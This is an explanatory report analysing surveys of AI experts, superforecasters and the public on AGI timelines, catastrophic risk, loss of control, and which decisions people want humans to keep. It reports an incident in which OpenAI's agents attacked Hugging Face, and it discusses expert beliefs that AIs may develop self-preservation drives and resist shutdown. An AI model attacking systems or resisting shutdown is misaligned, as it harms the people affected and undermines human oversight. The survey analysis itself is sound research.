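The experts were much more confident that AI would cause some serious harm. They gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They gave these forecasts before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so their estimates may have changed since.

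The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all economically useful desk work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.

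It would be easy to misread this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Since the date assumes that AGI arrives at all, the overall chance by then is about

0.80 × 50% = 40%

The experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 on the same assumption, or about 60% overall. The even-chance date therefore falls somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. (Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate.)

The question also asked panelists to forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but also expects colleagues to dispute it for another decade, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its first report because of a similar question, according to a reader's update to its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics had noticed that the report presented people's predictions of one another's answers as their own forecasts of AI progress.

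Some of the panel's near-term forecasts soon looked cautious. In the spring survey, experts predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the record at the time was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

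### Tools and agents among the experts

These surveys don't show why researchers disagree so much. Field looked for an explanation in their beliefs about what AI is. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
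|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
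| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who thought that AIs will remain tools also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They usually wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that AIs will have self-preservation drives and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

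These are clusters of beliefs, and an expert can hold beliefs from both. Field linked two statements in his diagram if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably agree with both if they think the danger is real but smaller than the headlines imply.

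On average, respondents in industry leaned toward agreeing both that AIs will remain tools without goals and that self-preservation drives will emerge. They might find both plausible, or they might just tend to agree with survey statements.

The averages for safety researchers, and so their contrast with everyone else, seem to depend on about eight people. The published breakdown is 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, which exactly matches 57, 14, 8 and 7 people. That makes 86 in total, not 111. Only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey, so the question about their work probably came late.

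Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his survey from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded his study and in which he took part. People who join a fellowship on the dangers of AI have probably thought hard about those dangers, but they were also likely to be worried before they joined.

### Does knowing the arguments change minds?

Experts who knew more about safety research were more worried. For example, 15% of the experts in Field's survey who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

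The correlation doesn't show that knowing about AI safety makes researchers worry. A researcher who already worries about AI will probably read about safety, and joining a safety fellowship could produce both the worry and the knowledge. Familiarity also predicts opinion only weakly. One concept in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

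Some of the differences could be due to chance. Of the roughly 23 participants who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the other participants. This 12-point gap is well within the margin of error, which is about 21 points because the groups are so small.

Field also ran an experiment relevant to his explanation, randomly assigning participants one of four short readings, including an excerpt by Russell on the dangers of AI and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted only slightly towards concern, and not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for doubt, the readings about the danger might have changed opinions more. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only about 22 of the 87 remaining participants were assigned each one, so the experiment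 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The study also gives conflicting accounts of how many experts know about instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" it. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it. Experts could also accept the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge.

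### Who counts as an expert, and who answers

These surveys define "expert" very differently. AAAI fellows have usually contributed to the field for more than ten years. Grace and colleagues required only one paper in an eligible venue in 2022, so a student could qualify. Field accepted people with graduate coursework or a year's professional experience. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) is broader still, with 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

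Each definition has its advantages. Computer scientists know how the systems work, but whether humans lose control also depends on companies, armies and governments, which economists and policy researchers may understand better. Expertise in any of these fields doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting.

FRI therefore also surveys "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In its 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts, according to Grace and colleagues. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This gives little reason to trust one group's extinction estimate over the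 other's, and accuracy over three years may not mean much for forecasts about 2100.

Discussion doesn't necessarily bring the two sides closer. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

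The choice of experts can change the result as much as the choice of words. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes a group it describes as junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, while 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%. By contrast, Grace and colleagues cite another 2023 survey, of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where we will end up with AI.

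Even with a good definition, most of the people invited don't answer. One reader argued in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Suppose that 47% of those who answered the first extinction question gave at least 10%, but only 20% of those who ignored the survey would have done so. With a response rate of 15%, the share among all the researchers would be

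0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 24%

or about half the published figure.

Grace thinks a bias this large is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Safety researchers were probably keener to take part, but only about 10% of participants had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Participants who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk.

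This last check is the most convincing, because people with no interest in the topic can't have been drawn to the survey by it. But it doesn't detect the absence of researchers who have thought about takeover, consider it nonsense and delete any email about the future of AI, because they would be missing from every group in the survey.

Some of the response bias may even make researchers look less worried than they are. Those who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers invited were women, so this can't have changed the overall result much.

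Field's survey is more prone to bias. His consent form said the survey was about AI safety, which may have attracted people already interested in the topic, and the fellowship added more of them. His figures probably overstate how concerned AI experts are, though we can't tell by how much.

### Experts who choose to speak

Newspaper readers mostly hear from individual experts, whose estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero. In the 2023 survey, about one in ten participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. That is about 270 people, so newspapers have many alarmed experts to quote even though they are a small minority.

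In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. His extinction forecast is much more alarming than the typical survey forecast. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid.

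Hubinger works at a leading AI company and may know about dangers that most of the panel can't see. But people who work on AI safety probably chose the job because they were worried, and those who speak publicly may be more worried than their colleagues. His estimate is evidence of what one well-informed person believes, but we can't infer from it how common that belief is among AI researchers.

The same goes for the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters known for the scenario "AI 2027". In its latest update, from November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. FRI's experts expected AGI decades later, but they had answered six months earlier and under a different definition.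 The group based its update mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Its forecasts cover AI's capabilities, not whether humans will lose control of it.

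## How far do experts and the public differ on the same questions?

Experts are less worried than the public about AI destroying humanity, escaping human control or taking jobs. They are about as worried as the public about false information and lax regulation, and in some studies more worried about elections, inequality and crime. The gap between the two groups is wide only on some questions, though Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, calls it "cavernous".

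To measure the gap, researchers have to ask both groups the same question. We can't compare the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers with the 27% of US voters who called extinction likely, because the 5% is a probability and the 27% is a share of people.

### A German survey of 71 predictions

The comparison that deals most directly with takeover comes from Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 German adults with 119 academic AI experts. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and *AI & Society* published a peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, in 2026.

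The researchers wrote 71 short predictions about AI in ten years' time and gave each person a random 15 of them. Respondents rated how likely each prediction was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The six-point scales had no middle option. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, where a likelihood below zero means people leaned towards "will not happen".

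Averaged over all the predictions, experts rated them as more likely than the public did (25.2 against 12.7) and less risky (19.3 against 34.7). Experts also saw more benefit (15.3 against −5.2) and judged the predictions less negatively overall (−4.0 against −19.7). These averages depend on which predictions the researchers included, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores.

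Experts gave the higher likelihood for 50 of the 71 predictions, but the ones closest to takeover were among the exceptions.

| "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 |
| has its own consciousness | −51.7 | −10.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −5.9 | 17.6 |
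| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 56.9 | 33.6 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87.4 | 39.4 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 |

The public's ratings exceeded the experts' most on the destruction of humanity, followed by personal loneliness and loss of control. Both groups leaned against AI destroying humanity within ten years, the experts far more firmly. The public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI, while the experts leaned against it. The experts expected AI to make independent decisions that affect people's lives, so they evidently didn't think such decisions would put AI beyond human control.

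### How solid is the German result?

Since each person rated only 15 of the 71 predictions, about 25 experts (119 × 15/71) and 232 members of the public (1,100 × 15/71) rated each one. The standard deviation of the likelihood ratings was about 67 points in both groups, which gives these rough 95% margins for a single prediction:

experts: 1.96 × 67.4/√25 ≈ 26 points

public: 1.96 × 66.7/√232 ≈ 9 points

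The experts' rating for loss of control could therefore lie between about −51 and 2, and the public's between about 10 and 27. For the destruction of humanity, the experts' range would start at −102, which is off the scale, because the calculation uses 67.4, the spread of ratings for all the predictions together. The spread for any one prediction is usually smaller, so the true margins are probably somewhat narrower.

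The gap between experts and the public is about 42 points for loss of control and 56 points for the destruction of humanity. Each has a margin of error of about 28 points, giving ranges of about 14 to 70 and 28 to 84. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance alone, but their sizes are very uncertain. They are also among the largest of 71 gaps, and chance tends to inflate the largest results in a long list.

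These margins are valid only for random samples, and the expert sample wasn't random. Brauner and colleagues invited about 450 researchers, some from their own networks, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Most of the 119 experts who took part were from Germany, and 11 rated their own knowledge of AI as basic. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so some of the difference may come from the translation. The public's answers are about two years old or more, since the researchers released a separate analysis of them in 2024.

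The public's other ratings suggest that some people weren't answering the question as written. Asked how good or bad it would be if AI destroyed humanity, the public gave an average rating of −43.4, almost the same as for AI causing personal loneliness (−43.5). They rated AI knowing everything about them slightly worse, at −47.0. Hardly anyone can believe that extinction is no worse than loneliness. Some people may have clicked carelessly, even though the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or rushed. Others may have found the idea of AI destroying humanity too absurd to rate seriously.

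Random clicking averages out at zero, so if many people answered carelessly, the public's likelihood rating for an improbable disaster would rise towards zero even if nobody thought it more likely. This could explain part of the gap on the destruction of humanity, but it can't explain the gap on loss of control, where the public's average was well above zero.

There is another way to check this. The public's ratings were generally closer together than the experts'. When experts rated two predictions 10 points apart, the public rated them only about 5.5 points apart on average. A line fitted through the 71 pairs of ratings gives

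expected public rating = 12.7 + 0.55 × (expert rating − 25.2)

The public's usual pattern of answers predicts a rating of −43 for AI destroying humanity, and the actual rating was 23 points higher. For humans losing control of AI, it predicts about −15, and the actual rating was 33 points higher. The public's rating for loss of control therefore departs further from its usual pattern, even though the public and experts differ less on that question.

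### Experts and the public in the United States

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has much larger samples but covers takeover less. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from its randomly recruited panel. To survey experts, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and emailed 7,933 of them. Roughly one in eight, 1,013 people, took part between August and October. Pew didn't weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

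The experts were far more hopeful than the public. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected to be positive. For medical care, the area where the public was most optimistic, the figures were 84% and 44%.

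Pew came closest to asking about takeover when it asked whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years. Among the public, 35% thought this extremely or very likely and 18% thought it unlikely, compared with 20% and 46% of experts. But a wave of fraud or a series of fatal car crashes could count as major harm, so the question doesn't measure fear of takeover. Pew also found that 40% of the public expected AI to think independently within 20 years, while 48% of experts considered this unlikely. In Germany, experts were also more skeptical than the public about AI consciousness.

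The two groups had similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Similar shares of the public (55%) and experts (57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. But most of the remaining experts were comfortable with the control they had, while most of the remaining public didn't know what they wanted.

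These surveys are more than two years old, but Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, notes that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still used them to compare expert and public optimism. The share of the public more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since (51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026), but experts may have changed their minds after two years of rapid progress.

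### Where experts are more worried

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts and the public about AI's likely impact by 2040. Experts were more worried than the public about most of the main concerns the two groups shared. The public sample was nationally representative, but the centre describes its canvassing of experts as "non-scientific", so the experts who replied may not be typical.

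The table lists results from the three comparisons. Those for the two German questions are average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100, and the rest are percentages.

| Question | Source | Experts | Public | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that humans can't control AI in ten years | Brauner and colleagues | −24.2 | 18.1 | Public |
| AI extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | Pew Research Center | 20% | 35% | Public |
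| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | Pew Research Center | 25% | 56% | Public |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | Pew Research Center | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | Pew Research Center | 70% | 66% | Little difference |
| AI will harm elections | Pew Research Center | 61% | 50% | Experts |
| Likelihood that criminals misuse AI | Brauner and colleagues | 90.5 | 67.7 | Experts |
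| Impact on privacy more negative than positive | Imagining the Digital Future Center | 79% | 66% | Experts |
| Impact on wealth inequality more negative than positive | Imagining the Digital Future Center | 70% | 37% | Experts |

Pew Research Center found that the public was more worried than experts about impersonation and the misuse of data, which are both things people do with AI. So the public seems to fear misuse too, even though some of these results might suggest that it fears AI itself while experts mostly fear what people will do with it, in line with the tool view.

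The choice of experts doesn't always make the results gloomier. Elon University's *Poll*, from July 2025, compares the views of 1,005 US adults and several hundred experts on how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. The university had canvassed the experts earlier, again without a random sample. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Among the public, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good to people's willingness to think deeply about complex subjects, and 14% expected the opposite.

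Experts don't necessarily give lower probabilities of extinction than the public does. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median was 3%, close to the 2% that members of the public gave when they answered in percentages. But the public's figure depends so heavily on the answer format that this comparison can't show that either group is more worried.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys both experts and members of the public. Its expert panel was chosen rather than randomly sampled, and had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a question similar to Pew's about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a positive impact, compared with 42.0% of the public.

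That gap of 15.5 points is much smaller than the 39-point gap in Pew's survey. The experts' share is almost the same in both surveys, so nearly all the difference comes from the public's answers. People who answer regular forecasting surveys about AI may differ from the rest of the public, or the answer options may have affected the results. Pew let people say that the impact would be equally positive and negative or that they weren't sure, and 49% of the public chose one of these. Either explanation seems more likely than Americans becoming more hopeful between 2024 and 2026, since most polls show the opposite.

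The institute's public group also expected slower progress. They thought it would take until 2037 for AI to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert forecast was 2030. On a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, experts rated AI's importance in 2040 at 8.06 on average and the public rated it at 7.25. The public in these surveys was less hopeful about AI and also expected less of it, so a belief in faster progress can't explain its pessimism.

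### Why the groups differ

One possible reason is that most AI experts are men, and men are more positive about AI in both groups. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected a positive impact on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about 74% of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

which would reduce the 39-point gap with the public to about 33 points. Gender therefore accounts for roughly a sixth of it. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive impact. Age, education and income may explain some of the rest. In the German study, for example, the median expert was about 37 and the median member of the public was 51.

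Trust in AI companies seems to explain little of the gap in optimism between university experts and the public. Among experts who worked at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Yet 55% of these experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, more than three times the public's share.

Experts also have more to gain from AI. In Pew's survey, 76% of them thought it was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. They may well be right, since people who work on AI tend to do well when it spreads. University researchers have a stake too, because their grants and careers depend on interest in the field. But only 56% of experts expected a positive impact on the country, so at least 20% expected to benefit without expecting the country to, and many evidently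 distinguish between the two. A personal stake also better explains experts' hopes about AI's effect on work than their calm about extinction, which would kill them too, though people may find it hard to believe that their own work is dangerous.

Another explanation is that experts and the public value different things. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that experts give less weight to risk when they judge AI overall. They fitted a formula for each group, in which V is a person's overall judgement of AI, R the perceived risk and B the perceived benefit:

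experts: V = −10.1 − 0.195R + 0.623B

public: V = −3.6 − 0.361R + 0.703B

An extra point of risk lowers the public's judgement by almost twice as much as the experts'. To find out how much this matters, we can put the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' formula:

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) ≈ −20.1

The public's actual average was −19.7, so members of the public would, on average, have judged AI just as negatively if they had weighed risks and benefits the way experts do. They were more negative than experts because they saw more risk and less benefit. The difference in how heavily the two groups weigh risk also mostly disappears when the researchers analyse the 71 predictions instead of the individual people. Values may still matter less directly, because they affect what a person considers useful or risky.

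Familiarity probably explains some of the difference in perceived benefits. In 2024, 98% of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had used one, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Someone who gets good results from AI every day has a reason to expect more of them. But people who already liked AI were also more likely to make a career of it.

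The effect of knowledge on fear of takeover is less clear. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's director of science and society research in 2025, lists the belief that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable among the main sources of public anxiety. People who build AI systems may find this less plausible because they routinely change them and switch them off. But in Field's survey, experts who knew more about AI safety research were more worried than their colleagues. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Knowing how a system works and knowing the arguments about where it might lead could therefore push people's opinions in opposite directions.

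### What happened when people heard the arguments

The Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held on 11 March 2026, gives some idea of how the arguments affect people who hear them. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

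Kestin and Soares compared people's estimates of the risk from unimpeded AI development before and after the event. Among the 89 matched participants, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from about 51% to 57%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, percentage points |
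|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and their confidence in them rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Before the event, how much people had heard about the subject made no significant difference to their estimates.

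If this result applies more widely, explaining the arguments to the public would make it more worried and widen its gap with experts. Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't be why the public fears a takeover more than experts do. The ten self-described experts seemed to react differently, but only two lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

However, there are good reasons not to apply the result more widely. The attendees had chosen to go to a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it was already about ten times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk.

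The study had no comparison group or follow-up, so it can't show whether the change lasted beyond that evening. It also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the person making them. To do that, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or a speaker who thinks the danger is overstated, then question both groups again some months later.

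## Which decisions do people want humans to make?

Most Americans have used AI, but very few want it to make binding decisions about people without supervision. Many would let it help a human decide, and about half want no AI at all in decisions such as parole or hiring.

### Final decisions about people

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers, surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. The survey covered five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved at all.

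People were more willing to let AI assist, but only 34% would accept this in hiring and 26% in parole. On parole, the 26%, the group of under 10% and the 54% at most who wanted no AI add up to less than 90%, so more than a tenth must have given some other answer, perhaps that they weren't sure.

The sample was opt-in, so careless answers have probably inflated the small share who would let AI decide. The result resembles an earlier one in Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, in which 7% to 9% of the state's residents surveyed in the summer of 2025 would let AI make the final decision on the same five matters.

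The line between assisting and deciding is less clear in practice than in a questionnaire. Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for one job. Software picks 50 of them, and a manager reads those and hires one person. The software has then made the final decision for the 950 people whose applications nobody read. Some of the 34% who would let AI assist in hiring may have had this arrangement in mind, while others may have imagined a manager who reads every application and then looks at the software's recommendation.

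### Which tasks people would give to AI

People are much more open to AI analysing data than to AI playing a role in personal or political matters. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pew's June 2025 survey, 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing new medicines. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* reports that in the same survey, only 33% wanted AI to have a role in selecting jurors and 27% in deciding how to govern the country. Two-thirds wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted none in advising people about their faith in God.

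Many people accept AI for some tasks that involve judging people, not just for analyzing data. In the same survey, 70% saw a role for AI in looking for fraud in government benefit claims, and 61% saw one in identifying crime suspects. Both tasks involve suspecting particular people of wrongdoing. Respondents may have assumed that an official or a court would make the final decision, but Pew asked only about a "role", which could mean anything from a suggestion to a verdict.

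CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* covers a survey of 2,500 US adults that the network conducted with YouGov in March 2026. People tended to be comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks that affect them less directly, such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, handling their finances, doing their taxes or driving their taxis.

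People seem to want humans in charge of some tasks because a mistake could cost them money or kill them, whether or not the task involves weighing a whole person. Diagnosis often does, since a doctor may have to consider a patient's whole situation. Preparing a tax return involves little of this judgment because the law supplies most of the formula, and a taxi driver doesn't have to judge anybody's character.

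In healthcare, too, the answers depend on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, which asked whether AI should work alone, work with a human doing the final review, or not be used. For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work alone and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on health insurance claims, 5% would let AI work alone and 46% wanted no AI. Many Americans may also distrust the insurers who would be using the AI, and this question can't separate that from distrust of the AI itself.

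Opinion on military AI also depends on the use described. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets by 51% to 36%, but were almost evenly split on using it for surveillance (45% in favour and 44% against). In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll*, voters leaned against AI in warfare generally, but more supported than opposed it when the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran.

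Trust in AI also depends on the task. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. At least 24% of the sample therefore trusted AI to give accurate information but not to make ethical decisions.

These differences may arise because people want humans to do whatever they think humans do better. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans still thought AI was worse than people at driving and at giving financial and medical advice. All three resemble tasks that people in the CBS News poll were reluctant to give AI.

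The share who thought AI was worse than people had fallen since 2023, by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. It had hardly changed for hiring recommendations. If people object to AI mainly because they think it makes more mistakes than humans, their objections should weaken as fewer of them believe this.

### If the AI were more accurate

Quinnipiac's March poll asked 1,397 adults to suppose there was proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. It then asked whether they would prefer to rely solely on information from the AI, solely on information from a human, or on a combination. Most (81%) chose the combination, while 14% chose the human alone and 3% chose the AI alone.

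The supposition removes the most obvious reason for wanting a human, which is the expectation of fewer mistakes. The 14% who still wanted a human alone either cared about something else or didn't accept the premise. Some probably didn't accept it, since 76% of people in the same poll thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, and it's difficult to put a belief like that aside for one question.

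Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted the 81% as a sign of low trust in AI. But a person who cares only about accuracy could also choose the combination, because a doctor may catch some of the AI's mistakes even if the AI makes fewer than the doctor does. Respondents were told that the AI was better than a human, but not that it was better than the two together.

"Both" is also an easy answer, because the question mentioned no drawbacks. A second reading takes a doctor's time, so patients might have to wait longer or pay more. Some of the 81% might give up the human reading if it delayed their results by two weeks.

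The question also doesn't specify who decides when the AI and the doctor disagree. Suppose the AI reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, the doctor reads 90 correctly, and they never misread the same scan. They will disagree on 15 scans, with the AI right on ten and the doctor right on five.

If the doctor always has the last word, the pair will get 90 scans right, no better than the doctor alone. If the AI always has the last word, they will get 95 right, and the doctor's reading will make no difference. They can do better than the AI alone only if someone can often tell which reading to believe. All three arrangements are "a combination of both", so the 81% who chose that answer may disagree about how to decide when the human and the AI differ.

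Forced choices can hide mixed feelings, but asking people to choose between the AI and the human, with no third option, would show how many would give up some accuracy to have a human read their scan.

The table compares Quinnipiac's result with those of the other polls that separated AI working alone from AI working with a human.

| Task or decision | Poll | AI alone | AI with a human | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
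| Translating for a patient | Yam and colleagues | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Reading a medical scan, if AI is more accurate | Quinnipiac University | 3% | 81% | 14% |
| Deciding on health insurance claims | Yam and colleagues | 5% | at most 49% | 46% |
| Hiring | Rutgers | under 10% | 34% | 45–54% |
| Parole | Rutgers | under 10% | 26% | 45–54% |

The share choosing AI with a human was by far the largest for medical scans, perhaps partly because respondents were asked to suppose that AI had been proven accurate. Yam and colleagues, who mentioned no such proof, found that about half or more were open to AI analysing and explaining scans and lab results with human review. If the proof explains most of the difference between the surveys, accuracy can persuade people to let AI take part, but hardly anyone to do without the doctor. But the surveys also differed in wording and answer options. To isolate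 the effect of the proof, Quinnipiac could ask a random half of its sample the same question without mentioning it.

Such a question would be harder to write about hiring or parole. A later biopsy can often show whether a scan was read correctly. A parole board can find out whether a released prisoner commits another crime, but not what a prisoner it refused to release would have done. People also disagree about how much weight the board should give remorse or the victim's wishes, so they may not agree on what an accurate decision would be.

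### People who use AI and people who don't

Using AI doesn't seem to make most people want it to decide. In the Rutgers survey, 27% used AI every day, and fewer than 10% would let it make the final decision on any one of the five matters. Even if everyone in the second group used AI every day, at least 63% of daily users (17/27) would not let it make the final decision on a given matter.

Many AI users don't even want AI to assist with these decisions. Only 28% of adults had never used a major AI tool, but 45% to 54% wanted no AI in these decisions. So at least 17% to 26% of adults, or about a quarter to a third of users, had used AI and still wanted it kept out.

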